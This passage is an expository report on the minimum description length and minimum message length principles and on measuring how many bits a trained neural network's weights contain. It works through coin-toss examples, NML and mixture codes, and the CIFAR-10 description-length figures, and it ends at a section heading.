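# Minimum description length applied to a model's parameters

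## What a description length is

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for learning from data, under which the best account of some data is the one that lets a sender write them down in the fewest bits. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published the idea in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). Statisticians use it mainly to choose between models of different complexity, for example to decide what degree a polynomial should have. Grünwald explains the reasoning in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Any regularity in data can be used to compress them, and learning consists in finding regularities, so the more one can compress the data, the more one has learned about them.

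Most statistical models have parameters, which are numbers estimated from the data, such as the bias of a coin, the coefficients of a polynomial, or the weights of a neural network. In the theory that Rissanen and Peter Grünwald went on to develop, description length is a measure of the data. Other researchers have applied the same measure to the parameters. They ask how many bits it takes to describe a trained network's weights, and hope the answer measures how complex the network is, how much it has learned, or how well it will do on new data. They disagree about what to describe and how to count the bits, and understanding the disagreement requires some coding theory.

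### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each object its own string of bits, called a codeword. Messages usually contain several codewords in a row, so the receiver has to know where each one ends. In a prefix code this is always clear, because no codeword is the beginning of another. In Grünwald's example, the symbols a, b and c are coded as 0, 10 and 11. If c were coded as 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a.

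A prefix code, in which no codeword begins another, can have only a limited number of short codewords. If its codewords have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all of them is at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves it by treating each codeword as the start of a binary fraction. The codeword 10 covers every number whose expansion begins 0.10, an interval of length one quarter, and a codeword of ℓ bits covers an interval of length 2^(−ℓ). Because the code is a prefix code, these intervals do not overlap, and since they all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality has a matching prefix code, which can be built by cutting intervals of the right sizes off the left end of the line from 0 to 1, longest first, and reading off their codewords.

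Any probability distribution P can be turned into a prefix code by giving each object a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. An object with probability 1/8, for example, gets a 3-bit codeword. Such a code exists because the probabilities sum to 1, so the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any prefix code assigns the probability 2^(−ℓ) to an object whose codeword has ℓ bits. Using the code does not require believing that the distribution generated the data. According to his obituary in the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter (2020), Rissanen held that probability models are languages for describing patterns, and that one should never think of them as true.

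The rounding can considerably lengthen the code for a small object, since even a very predictable coin toss takes at least one bit if each toss has its own codeword. But the sender can treat a whole sequence of tosses as a single object with a single probability, and then rounding adds at most one bit to the entire message. MDL researchers therefore ignore the rounding and allow fractional code lengths. They also never build the codes, because they only need the lengths.

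If the data come from a distribution P, no code is shorter on average than the one that corresponds to P. A sender who uses another distribution Q needs extra bits. The average number of extra bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which is the mean, under P, of log₂(P/Q). No code is likely to compress pure noise by much, because there are far more long sequences than short strings to represent them. Grünwald calculates that the chance of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This holds only if the sender and the receiver fix the code before they see the tosses, since afterwards they could always choose a code that represents the observed sequence as "1". The same condition applies to codes for parameters, where it is much easier to break by accident.

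### The two-part code

If nobody knows the right distribution in advance, the sender and receiver can still agree on a family of candidates, such as all coins with a bias between 0 and 1.

From here on, this report follows Blier and Ollivier (2018), *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, in calling a single distribution a model and a whole family of distributions a model class. A coin with bias 0.7 is a model, and the set of all coins is a model class. Likewise, a network architecture is a model class, and training picks one model from it. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, much of the MDL literature instead uses "model" for the whole family. Grünwald calls a single member a "point hypothesis".

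A single distribution determines a code, but a family of distributions does not. Rissanen's solution in 1978 was a message in two parts. The first part states the parameters θ, and the second states the data D with the code that belongs to θ:

total length = L(θ) + L(D | θ), where L(D | θ) = −log₂ P(D | θ)

The sender chooses the θ that minimizes the sum. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points, which leaves no errors to encode in the second part, but its n coefficients make the first part long. A straight line has only two coefficients but may leave large errors, which make the second part long. The shortest total usually lies somewhere in between, and finding it determines both the number of parameters and their values.

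Once θ is given, there is only one sensible choice for L(D | θ), but L(θ) depends on a code for parameters that somebody has to pick. Grünwald concedes that the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another. A more basic difficulty is that a real number has infinitely many digits, so the sender must decide how finely to round it.

### A thousand coin tosses

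Before MDL had a name, Wallace and Boulton used coin tossing in 1968 as a test case for a closely related principle, minimum message length. *2-State and Binomial Distributions* retells their example with a receiver who knows the number of tosses but not the number of heads.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 700 of 1,000 tosses. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 bits. The best-fitting bias is 0.7, and with a code based on it, each head takes −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.515 bits, each tail takes −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.737 bits, and the whole sequence takes about 881 bits. The receiver can't decode those 881 bits without knowing the bias, so the sender must send that too. If the two agree beforehand to divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2^b equal intervals and allow only their midpoints as biases, specifying the bias takes b bits.

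| Bits for the bias | Best midpoint | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 890.5 | 891.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 899.2 | 901.2 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 881.8 | 884.8 |
| 4 | 0.7188 | 882.5 | 886.5 |
| 5 | 0.7031 | 881.3 | 886.3 |
| 10 | 0.6997 | 881.3 | 891.3 |
| 32 | 0.7000 | 881.3 | 913.3 |

With 32 bits, the precision of an ordinary floating-point number, the sender sends about 27 more bits than the 5-bit grid needs, and they barely shorten the encoded data. The totals for the coarse grids vary irregularly by chance, and a different number of heads would have favoured a different grid. The 3-bit grid gives the shortest total because one of its midpoints happens to lie close to 0.7, and the 1-bit grid beats the 2-bit grid for a similar reason.

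To remove the luck, average over where in its cell the observed frequency falls. Let p be the observed fraction of heads, and suppose that the sender states p + d instead. The bits for the tosses are at their minimum at p, so for small errors the excess grows with the square of d. It comes to about n·d² / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)) bits for n tosses. With cells of width w = 2^(−b), the error d lies anywhere between −w/2 and w/2, and d² averages w²/12. Stating the bias, and having rounded it, then costs on average

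b + n · 4^(−b) / (24 ln 2 · p(1 − p)) bits.

Each further bit of precision adds 1 to the first term and divides the second by four. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at

b = ½ log₂ n − ½ log₂(12 p(1 − p)).

For the coin this is 4.98 − 0.67, or about 4.3 bits, which in practice means a grid of 4 or 5 bits. With four times as many tosses, the best precision rises by one bit. We can estimate the bias from n tosses only to within about √(p(1 − p)/n), here 0.0145, and much finer digits describe chance variation in the sample. Grünwald makes the same point about a code that includes the exact count of heads. The count takes log₂(n + 1) bits, about 10 here, for a total of 891 bits. This spaces the possible values 1/n apart, but a spacing of order 1/√n would be enough and would take half as many bits.

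The result carries over to well-behaved model classes with k parameters. According to Roos's *Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best accuracy for each parameter is of order 1/√n. The total description length is the code length under the best-fitting model, plus (k/2) log₂ n, plus a remainder that does not grow with n.

In *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, Gao, Li and Vitányi tested the trade-off on two small learning problems. In one they had to choose how densely to sample the strokes of handwritten characters, and in the other how many hidden nodes to give a neural network that modelled a robot arm. Both times, the setting with the shortest total description also did best on unseen examples. This is the result people hope to get from using description length, but two small experiments don't establish that it holds in general.

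### Kolmogorov complexity

The coin's code captures only one kind of regularity. It uses 881 bits for any sequence with 700 heads, even one in which all the heads come first, which a one-line program could print. Kolmogorov complexity removes this restriction by measuring the length of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose language, that prints an object and then halts. A sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 over and over has a very short program, but for 10,000 fair coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself. Gao and colleagues use the prefix version, in which no program is the beginning of another, so program lengths obey the Kraft inequality as in any prefix code. Changing the language changes the values by at most a constant. The greater obstacle to using Kolmogorov complexity is that no procedure can compute it for every object.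 Rissanen came across these ideas during a year in Sweden in 1973–74, and the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter quotes him as saying that they "set my mind in fire". Practical MDL replaces the general-purpose language with narrower codes whose shortest descriptions we can find.

### Coding the data or coding the parameters

A two-part code includes the parameters only to shorten the total message. The sender states the coin's bias because the tosses can then be encoded in fewer bits, and a code that did the same job without stating the bias would be better. Someone who wants to know what a trained network contains looks instead for the shortest code for the parameters themselves, regardless of how many bits the data take. Both lengths are called description length, but they can differ greatly.

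In the coin example, describing the bias takes 4 or 5 bits and describing the tosses takes 881. For a million tosses at the same bias, the figures are about 9 bits and 881,000, because the description of the tosses grows in proportion to their number, n, while the description of the bias grows only with the logarithm of n.

When a large network is trained on few labels, its weights can take far more bits to send than the labels themselves. Blier and Ollivier consider CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The sender and receiver both have the images, so only the labels need to be sent. Without a model, this takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 166,000. A network that classifies about 93% of test images correctly needs more than 428 million bits for its weights alone, at the usual 32 bits per weight. This is over 2,500 times as many bits as the labels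 take without a model. Pruning and rounding the weights brings a network of similar accuracy down to about 14 million bits, which is still more than 80 times as many. But when Blier and Ollivier used a code that never sends the weights, and instead predicts each new batch of labels with a network trained on the earlier ones, the labels took only 45,300 bits.

The rule from the coin example does not close the gap. At 32 bits each, 428 million bits encode about 13 million weights. The rule gives each weight half of log₂ 50,000, or 7.8 bits, for a total of roughly 104 million bits. It also assumes many observations per parameter, and here there are about 270 parameters per observation.

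The weights may contain far less information than the hundreds of millions of bits used to write them out. A receiver who has the images, the training program and its random seed needs only the labels to rerun the training and get the same weights, provided that the program runs identically on both machines. In that case, 166,000 bits are enough to specify all 13 million weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model with billions of parameters, trained from a random start on only a few data points, must be highly compressible, yet methods that work on the finished weights fail to compress it much, because the weights are typically neither sparse nor otherwise simple to write down. So a large part of the gap may come from how the weights are written out.

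Researchers have taken five views on what to describe. They disagree about which compressor to use, whether parameter settings that define the same model should have the same description length, and whether a short description predicts performance on new data.

1. Code the data with one code built from the whole model class, a so-called universal code, and never state the parameters; Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace this line back to the two-part code, the oldest code of the kind.
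2. Write the parameters out to a chosen precision, as in minimum message length, where, according to *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022), the message has to encode a model as well as the data.
3. Count only the precision that the parameters need, by letting each weight be uncertain and charging for how far that uncertainty departs from a distribution agreed on beforehand.
4. Describe the training that produced the parameters, so that the receiver can repeat it and obtain the same network.
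5. Split the parameters into components and describe, for each input, only the components that the network uses on that input.

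## First view: code the data and never state the parameters

Rissanen spent much of the two decades after 1978 replacing the two-part code. In *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (1984), he connected data coding to prediction and estimation, and began to use codes that predict each item from the earlier ones. In 1987 he added codes that average over a whole model class. In 1996 he adopted the normalised maximum likelihood code, which the information theorist Shtarkov had described in 1987. None of these codes states the parameters. Each gives one length for the data relative to the class, and Rissanen called the shortest such length the stochastic complexity of the data. He argued in 1987 that once a model reaches this length, nobody can learn anything more from the data with the available models.

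### Why the two-part code looked crude

Grünwald calls the two-part code "crude" and its successors "refined". He admits the labels are a teaching device, since Rissanen's early papers already chose the parameter code by a worst-case rule. But that rule required dividing the parameter space into cells, which was cumbersome, and practitioners mostly used whatever parameter code seemed reasonable.

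The thousand coin tosses show how much the choice matters. If they all land tails, a coin with bias 0 predicts them perfectly, so the best fit takes 0 bits. The lowest midpoint on the 5-bit grid is 1/64, under which a thousand tails take 22.7 bits. Adding the 5 bits for the bias makes the message 27.7 bits longer than the best fit. For 700 heads, the same grid gives a message only 5.0 bits longer than the best fit.

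Suppose instead that we describe the coin by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees, with p = sin² φ, and space 32 midpoints evenly over the angle. The possible coins are the same, and specifying a grid point still takes 5 bits. But the points are now closer together near biases of 0 and 1, so the all-tails message takes only 5.9 bits more than the best fit, down from 27.7. Each grid divides its own parameter into 32 equal steps, and the two-part recipe alone gives no reason to prefer either.

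The second complaint is that two-part codes waste bits. The 891-bit code, for example, sends the exact number of heads and then the tosses. After the receiver has been told that there were 700 heads, the second part still reserves codewords for sequences with 699 or 701 heads, which the sender would always announce with a different count. If the code numbers only the sequences with exactly 700 heads, the second part shrinks to 876.1 bits and the total to 886.1. In *Fisher Information and Stochastic Complexity* (1996), Rissanen obtained a sharper code length by "removing an inherent redundancy in earlier two-part codes". Every two-part code has some of this redundancy, because it gives a sequence a separate codeword for each parameter setting under which the sequence is possible, and the sender needs only the shortest.

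### The normalised maximum likelihood code

Ideally, the sender would encode every sequence x in −log₂ P(x | θ̂(x)) bits, where θ̂(x) is the set of parameters that best fits x, but no code can do this for all sequences. With two coin tosses, for example, each sequence's probability under its own best-fitting coin is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each of the two mixed sequences. These probabilities add up to 2.5, and the Kraft inequality allows at most 1.

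The remedy is to divide by the sum:

P_NML(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / C, where C = Σ P(y | θ̂(y)) over all sequences y of the same length.

With two tosses, C is 2.5, so HH and TT each get a probability of 0.4, and HT and TH each get 0.1. Dividing by C lengthens every codeword by log₂ C bits, here 1.32. The quantity log₂ C is the parametric complexity of the class. It is larger when the class can fit more sequences well, and it is zero for a class with only one model.

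Coding theorists call the extra code length beyond that of the best-fitting model the regret. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code has the smallest worst-case regret of any code. Its regret is log₂ C on every sequence. Any other distribution also sums to at most 1, so it must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence exceeds log₂ C. This proof does not assume that a model in the class generated the data. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) reports that Rissanen later proved an optimality result that also covers data from outside the class.

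For a thousand tosses, the complexity of the coin class is 5.3 bits, whether all of them land tails or 700 land heads. With 700 heads, the total is 886.6 bits, slightly more than the 5-bit grid needs, because one of the grid's midpoints happens to lie near 0.7. NML is slightly worse than the grid in such cases, but it avoids the grid's 27.7-bit loss when every toss lands tails.

Adding the complexity to the code length also protects against overfitting. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* calculates a complexity of 2.22 bits for ten tosses. If three of the ten are heads, the best-fitting coin codes the sequence in 8.8 bits, or 11.0 with the complexity added. A fair coin takes only 10 bits, so three heads in ten tosses don't justify adopting a biased coin, even though it fits better.

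### What the complexity counts

For long sequences the sum has a simple approximation. Group the coin sequences by their number of heads, h. Each group contributes the probability that a coin with bias p = h/n lands heads exactly h times, which is about 1/√(2πn·p(1 − p)). Neighbouring values of p are 1/n apart, so adding up the groups amounts to n times an integral over p:

C ≈ √(n/2π) · ∫ dp / √(p(1 − p)) = √(n/2π) · π

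For n = 1,000 this is 39.6, and its logarithm is again 5.3 bits. (Grünwald's tutorial prints a constant that is 3 bits too low, because it uses p(1 − p) for a quantity that should be 1/(p(1 − p)).)

The general formula for a well-behaved class with k parameters is

log₂ C = (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ + a remainder that vanishes as n grows.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how fast the expected code length rises as the parameters move away from the right values. For the coin it is 1/(p(1 − p)), the same factor that determined how much rounding the bias lengthened the code. Where the Fisher information is large, small changes in the parameters are easy to detect in the data, and that region adds more to the integral.

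Grünwald therefore interprets the complexity, log C, as the logarithm of the number of models distinguishable from n observations. In a class of M models, C equals M minus the sum, over all models, of the probability that data from that model fit another model better. With a thousand tosses, data from one of the 32 coins on the 5-bit grid often fit a neighbouring coin better, so C is about 25. The full class contains infinitely many coins, but its C for a thousand tosses is only about 40.

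The first term depends only on the number of parameters, and the integral accounts for the rest. Grünwald's example compares two psychophysical laws relating the strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength, Stevens' y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b). Both have two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials. It can take more shapes, so its parametric complexity is larger, and a method that only counts parameters would miss this difference.

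Relabelling the parameters leaves the complexity unchanged, because C depends only on the highest probability of each sequence under the class, which is the same for any labelling. In the approximate formula, stretching part of the parameter space by a factor of two divides the Fisher information there by four and its square root by two, so the integral stays the same. For the coin, the Fisher information in terms of the angle φ is 4 everywhere, and the integral is 2 × π/2 = π, as before. Spacing the grid evenly over the angle worked well because the Fisher information is constant in φ.

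Grünwald warns that the formula requires k to be much smaller than n. The Fisher information must also behave regularly, which it does not for singular models such as neural networks.

### Mixing the models

A second universal code averages the models. Give each parameter setting a weight w(θ), with the weights summing to 1, and code the data with

P_mix(x) = Σ P(x | θ) w(θ),

or with the corresponding integral if the parameters are continuous. Bayesian statisticians call the weights a prior and the result the marginal likelihood. A two-part code with the same weights has to choose one θ, and gives x the length −log₂ P(x | θ) − log₂ w(θ). Since a sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, the mixture code is never longer, and it is strictly shorter whenever a second setting could also have produced the data.

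For the coin with equal weights on all biases, the mixture is equivalent to a code that sends the count, then the sequence's index among all sequences with that count. It does well in the middle of the range and worse at the ends. Harold Jeffreys proposed weights proportional to √(det I(θ)), which even out this difference. The table shows how many more bits each code needs than the best-fitting coin would for 1,000 tosses.

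| Code | 700 heads | 500 heads | No heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit grid, even in the bias | 5.0 | 5.7 | 27.7 |
| 5-bit grid, even in the angle | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Exact count, then the matching bias | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 4.8 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' weights | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| NML | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Barron, Rissanen and Yu showed in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (1998) that NML, mixture and predictive codes all reach the stochastic complexity up to terms that vanish as the data grow. Grünwald says a well-designed two-part code does nearly as well, with an excess over NML that stays bounded for any number of parameters and shrinks towards zero as that number grows. So the complaint against two-part codes is mainly that people design them badly. Grünwald and Roos add that after 30 years nobody has found a conceptual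 or mathematical reason why MDL should need a grid.

They also cite practical evidence from learning which variables in a dataset depend on which. Scores built from NML came very close to Bayesian scores whose priors suited the data. The usual Bayesian scores failed when their priors fit the data poorly.

### What this implies for a trained network

If description length is a property of data relative to a class, complexity belongs to a network's architecture rather than to the trained network. It reflects how many datasets the architecture could fit with some setting of its weights. A trained network taken alone is a class with one member, so its parametric complexity is zero however many weights it has. Someone who needs parameters can choose the class that gives the data the shortest code, then take the member that fits best. According to Grünwald, this was the first way to estimate parameters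 with refined MDL.

Training complicates this, because it rarely finds the best fit. Grünwald discusses model classes for which the available algorithms reach only a local optimum. The sum C should then use the probability that the algorithm's own solution gives to each dataset, which makes the complexity smaller. For neural networks, complexity would therefore depend on both the architecture and the training procedure.

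Grünwald and Roos call the work on coding network weights a "less direct" use of MDL, because the researchers start from a set of weights found by any method. Those researchers then argue that the network should do well on new data if the weights and the data given the weights together make a short message.

The first view works poorly for very flexible model classes, though. Suppose some setting of the weights can fit any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. Each of the 10^50,000 possible labellings then adds about 1 to the sum, so the parametric complexity is 166,000 bits, and NML saves nothing over encoding the labels without a model. The predictive code of Blier and Ollivier needed only 45,300 bits for the real labels, because it gives random labellings longer codes. NML has the same regret on every labelling, even though almost all of them are noise that nobody expects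 to see.

How one divides the candidates into classes also matters. Grünwald imagines a list of classes, each containing a single Markov chain, a model in which each symbol depends on the few before it. Each class has zero complexity, so the shortest code would always come from a chain that memorises the data. He avoids this by adding the bits needed to identify the class the sender used. If every setting of a network's weights formed its own class, those bits would encode the parameters. Grünwald concedes that different divisions can be equally justified and can lead to different conclusions on small samples, but says that every method which chooses a class and its parameters together has the same problem.

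### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

For many ordinary classes, C is infinite. For normal distributions with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean, the complexity is log₂(R√n / (σ√2π)) bits if the sample mean must lie in a range of width R. Each doubling of the range adds one bit, and without a limit on the range the code does not exist. Grünwald and Roos say that the same happens for almost every parametric class on unbounded data, and *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* covers the problem at length.

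Cutting off the range makes the sum finite, but the code length then depends on an arbitrary boundary, and Grünwald advises against this approach. Rissanen's first solution was to have the sender state a rough bound on the mean and then use the NML code for that range. The extra code length grows only with the logarithm of the complexity. In 2001 Rissanen proposed normalising a second time, over the bounds, so that the sender doesn't have to state one separately. The code length still changes if the zero point of the scale is moved.

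The current solution is a luckiness function v(θ), which gives each parameter setting a non-negative weight. The sender maximises P(x | θ)·v(θ) where NML would maximise P(x | θ), and normalises as before. If θ_v is the setting that achieves the maximum, the data take

−log₂ P(x | θ_v) − log₂ v(θ_v) + log₂ C_v bits,

where C_v is the new sum. A sender whose data suit a setting with a large v is lucky and gets a short code from a small sample. The weights need not sum to 1, and they express no belief. One may favour networks with few non-zero weights because they might already predict well, without thinking that the truth is simple. Where equal weights give a finite sum, Grünwald and Roos usually prefer them. Otherwise they recommend setting aside the first few observations and using the probability that θ gives them as v(θ).

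This works well for a normal distribution, where a few observations locate the mean. For a large network, it removes much of the difference between the first view and the two-part code, because the term −log₂ v(θ) is a penalty on one particular setting of the parameters. If v is a probability distribution on a grid, C_v is at most 1, and treating it as exactly 1 gives back the two-part code. Grünwald and Roos describe the two-part code as a special case of NML with a luckiness function. They interpret the lasso in the same way, as a regression method whose penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients plays the part of −log v. So once a class is flexible enough to need a luckiness function, somebody has to decide which parameter settings to penalise least. The first view still differs in that v does not have to correspond to a code for parameters.

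### Sums that nobody can compute

Even when C is finite, it can be infeasible to compute. For the coin, and more generally for data with a fixed number of categories, algorithms can compute it in time proportional to n. Suzuki and Yamanishi, in *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (2018), extended exact calculation to several continuous classes. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) addresses the step in such calculations that turns an integral over all possible data into an integral over parameters. But *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (2025) still describes the sum as intractable in general. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, the definition requires one training run on each of the 10^50,000 labellings. The approximate formula doesn't help, because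 it assumes many more observations than parameters.

In *Conditional NML Universal Models*, Rissanen and Roos identify a second shortcoming. NML does not define a random process, because the probabilities it gives to sequences of length n are not consistent with those for length n + 1, so it cannot be used to predict. They propose a conditional version that predicts one item at a time.

The usual reply is that NML is a standard for judging other codes, and that one can use the practical code that comes closest to it. For networks, this has meant predictive codes, which need only one sequence of training runs, on the observed data. But one then cannot know how far a predictive code's length is from the NML length.

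### When every model is wrong

Rissanen wanted a method that would make sense even if no model in the class was true. In 2007 he dismissed the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful, arguing that it means nothing unless some model is true. MDL can fail badly when no model in the class is true, which is awkward given his aim.

Suppose, for example, that a class contains two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.1 and 0.9, and that the real coin's probability is 0.45. The 0.1 coin is the better approximation. Each head shortens the 0.9 coin's code by log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits relative to the 0.1 coin's, and each tail lengthens it by the same amount. In 100 tosses, the real coin has about a 3% chance of landing heads at least 55 times, which makes the 0.9 coin's code shorter by at least 31.7 bits. If the 0.1 coin had generated the data, the chance of such a result would have been below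 one in three billion. In general, a distribution fixed in advance has a probability of at most 2^(−K) of compressing the data by at least K bits more than the true distribution does. This generalizes the rule that nobody compresses fair coin tosses by many bits. The proofs that MDL finds good models rely on this bound, which need not hold when the best available approximation replaces the true distribution.

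More tosses would settle the choice between two coins, but with infinitely many classes, more data may not help. In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007), Grünwald and Langford constructed cases in which MDL keeps choosing an inferior class no matter how much data it gets, even though another class on the list is closer to the truth and predicts better.

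Their examples were artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the same problem in ordinary linear regression. Their models assumed equally noisy observations, while in the data some were noisier than others. As the sample grew, the Bayesian posterior moved to models with more and more parameters. MDL eventually recovers when the number of classes is finite, but Grünwald and Roos note that it can choose arbitrarily bad classes at fairly large sample sizes. They also cite a 2016 thesis by de Heide that found the problem in some real datasets.

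Grünwald and van Ommen fix this by raising each likelihood P(x | θ) to a power η, the learning rate, which is usually below 1. Each bit of improved fit then counts as only η bits, so a model needs stronger evidence to be preferred. In the two-coin example, any η up to about 0.09 makes the broken rule hold again. The lead of 31.7 bits then counts as less than 3 bits, which is not surprising for an event with a 3% chance. The right η depends on how wrong the models are, and neither standard MDL nor standard Bayesian inference can learn it from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen provide a separate procedure for learning it, SafeBayes, and call its results on their data "quite encouraging". Grünwald and Roos expect the same change to work for MDL codes in general.

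When the repair sets η below 1, the adjusted probabilities of all sequences add up to more than 1, so −η log₂ P(x | θ) is not the length of any code. NML's guarantee about regret holds for every sequence, so it still holds when every model is wrong. But in that case the shortest description of the data no longer reliably identifies the best model, and choosing a model safely requires minimising something other than the number of bits.

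## Second view: write the parameters out

Rissanen took the parameters out of the message because they made it longer than necessary. The computer scientist Chris Wallace wanted them included. His principle, minimum message length (MML), is ten years older than MDL. In MML, the message is an explanation of the data, so it must state a hypothesis in full and then encode the data as if the hypothesis were true, even if leaving the hypothesis out would make the message shorter.

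Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An Information Measure for Classification*, applied the idea to classification. They treated the measurements of each thing as a message, and defined the best classification as the one that allows the shortest record of all the measurements. Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, used the same kind of message for statistical models in general. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes Not Bust*, later gave a philosophical defence of the principle. They held that it provides an exact measure of a theory's simplicity and a way to tell when a more complex theory is better.

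### Which values the sender may state

Sender and receiver need a list of parameter values that the first part can name. The ideal version, strict MML, picks the list that gives the shortest message on average, over all the data that might turn up. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* works this out for the number of heads in ten tosses, when every bias is equally likely beforehand. The best list has only four biases: 0, 0.25, 0.7 and 1. The sender states 0.25 after one to four heads and 0.7 after five to nine. The message then averages 3.65 bits. A list with only the fair coin needs 5.01 bits, and a list with a separate bias for every count needs 4.9. (The paper prints 9.84 for the last figure, about twice the correct value.)

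Finding the best list is NP-complete in general, and no general algorithm exists for more than one parameter. In practice people use the approximation that Wallace and Freeman published in 1987.

### The Wallace–Freeman formula

For k parameters, the length in bits is

−log₂ π(θ) + ½ log₂ det J(θ) + (k/2) log₂ κ + k/(2 ln 2) − log₂ P(D | θ).

The last term is the familiar code length of the data, and the other four are the price of the parameters.

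- π(θ) is the prior density, which expresses how plausible the sender and receiver find each setting before they see the data. Plausible settings get short codewords.
- J(θ) is the Fisher information of the whole sample, or n times the information from a single observation. The larger it is, the more finely the sender has to state the parameters.
- κ is the lattice constant, which depends on the shape of the cells that divide up the parameter space. For one parameter the cells are intervals and κ is 1/12. With more parameters the cells can be rounder, which wastes slightly less, and κ falls to 0.080 for two parameters and 0.076 for five.
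- k/(2 ln 2) is the average number of bits that rounding adds to the data, 0.72 for each parameter.

For the coin with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and a uniform prior over all biases, the density is 1 everywhere, so the first term is zero. J is 1,000/0.21, or about 4,762, which contributes 6.11 bits, and the lattice constant subtracts 1.79. Stating the bias therefore takes 4.32 bits, which corresponds to cells about 0.05 wide. Rounding adds 0.72 bits, so the parameter accounts for about 5.0 bits of a message about 886.3 bits long.

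A sender who is sure that the coin favours heads can spread the prior evenly only between 0.5 and 1. The density at 0.7 is then 2, which saves one bit, but the code cannot describe a coin that favours tails.

The formula also replaces the arbitrary choice between a grid evenly spaced in the bias and one evenly spaced in the angle with a choice of prior. Any smooth relabelling of the parameter changes the prior density and √J by the same factor, so encoding it takes 4.32 bits whether we use the bias or the angle.

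### The dispute with Rissanen

In 1996, Rissanen removed the redundancy in two-part codes by deleting the codewords that become useless once the sender has stated the parameters. He called this completing the code.

Wallace and Dowe, in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999), agree that deleting the unused codewords shortens the message, but object that it also destroys the reason for believing the stated bias. Suppose the sender halves the spacing of the grid. Naming a grid point now takes one more bit, but each point covers only half as many datasets, so deleting the unused codewords saves at least one bit in the second part. Finer grids are therefore never worse, and the trade-off that fixed the precision disappears. Eventually each grid point corresponds to a single number of heads. The second part then only has to identify one of the sequences with 700 heads, which are all equally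 probable under any bias. The message would be just as long if the codeword for 700 heads were labelled "bias 0.2".

For 1,000 tosses, Wallace and Dowe calculate that their two-part code is on average only 0.25 bits longer than the mixture code with the same prior, and never more than about 1.6 bits longer. In *Rejoinder*, they reply to Rissanen that the message is of course redundant as a record of the data, since it also records estimates of the parameters. They call this "a difference of objective, not a contradiction".

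That seems right, though it leaves open whether inference needs a stated parameter. A receiver who has decoded the tosses can estimate the bias from them. In return for the quarter of a bit, we get a rule for choosing the estimate and its precision, which someone content to take the best-fitting member of the class doesn't need. Wallace and Dowe reply that classes are often a matter of taste. Polynomials could be grouped by degree, or by the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute them. By degree, x²³ is simpler than x³², but x³² takes fewer steps because it needs only five squarings.

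They also disagreed about priors. Rissanen wanted to avoid subjective ones. Wallace and Dowe think that every investigator has expectations and should state them, and that the substitutes for subjective priors are worse. The Jeffreys prior, for instance, depends on how sensitive the measuring instrument is. Someone standing inside a circular railway track, close to one side, would have to believe that the train is more likely to be on that side, just because they can locate it more precisely there.

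NML has a related problem, because its sum includes data that never occurred. In one of Wallace and Dowe's examples, an experiment is to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, and it reaches 100 successes at trial 469. A laboratory assistant then reports that the equipment would have broken after trial 500. This changes the parametric complexity, even though the observed data are the same. Wallace and Dowe call the difference substantial, but it is only about half a bit. With no limit on the number of trials, however, the complexity is infinite. The Wallace–Freeman formula does better here. If the coin tosser had planned to stop at the 700th head, J at a bias of 0.7 would still be 4,762, and stating the bias would take the same number of bits.

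The choice of prior matters little for a coin. If two people's prior densities at 0.7 differ by a factor of two, their description lengths differ by one bit, however many tosses they see. But if their densities differ by that factor for each of the 13 million weights in the CIFAR-10 network, their description lengths differ by 13 million bits, about 80 times the number needed to encode the labels without any model.

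The formula also fails for many networks. If some change in the weights does not affect the outputs, det J is zero and the formula gives a length of minus infinity. Writing out a network's weights exactly requires designing a code for them.

### Weights as fractions

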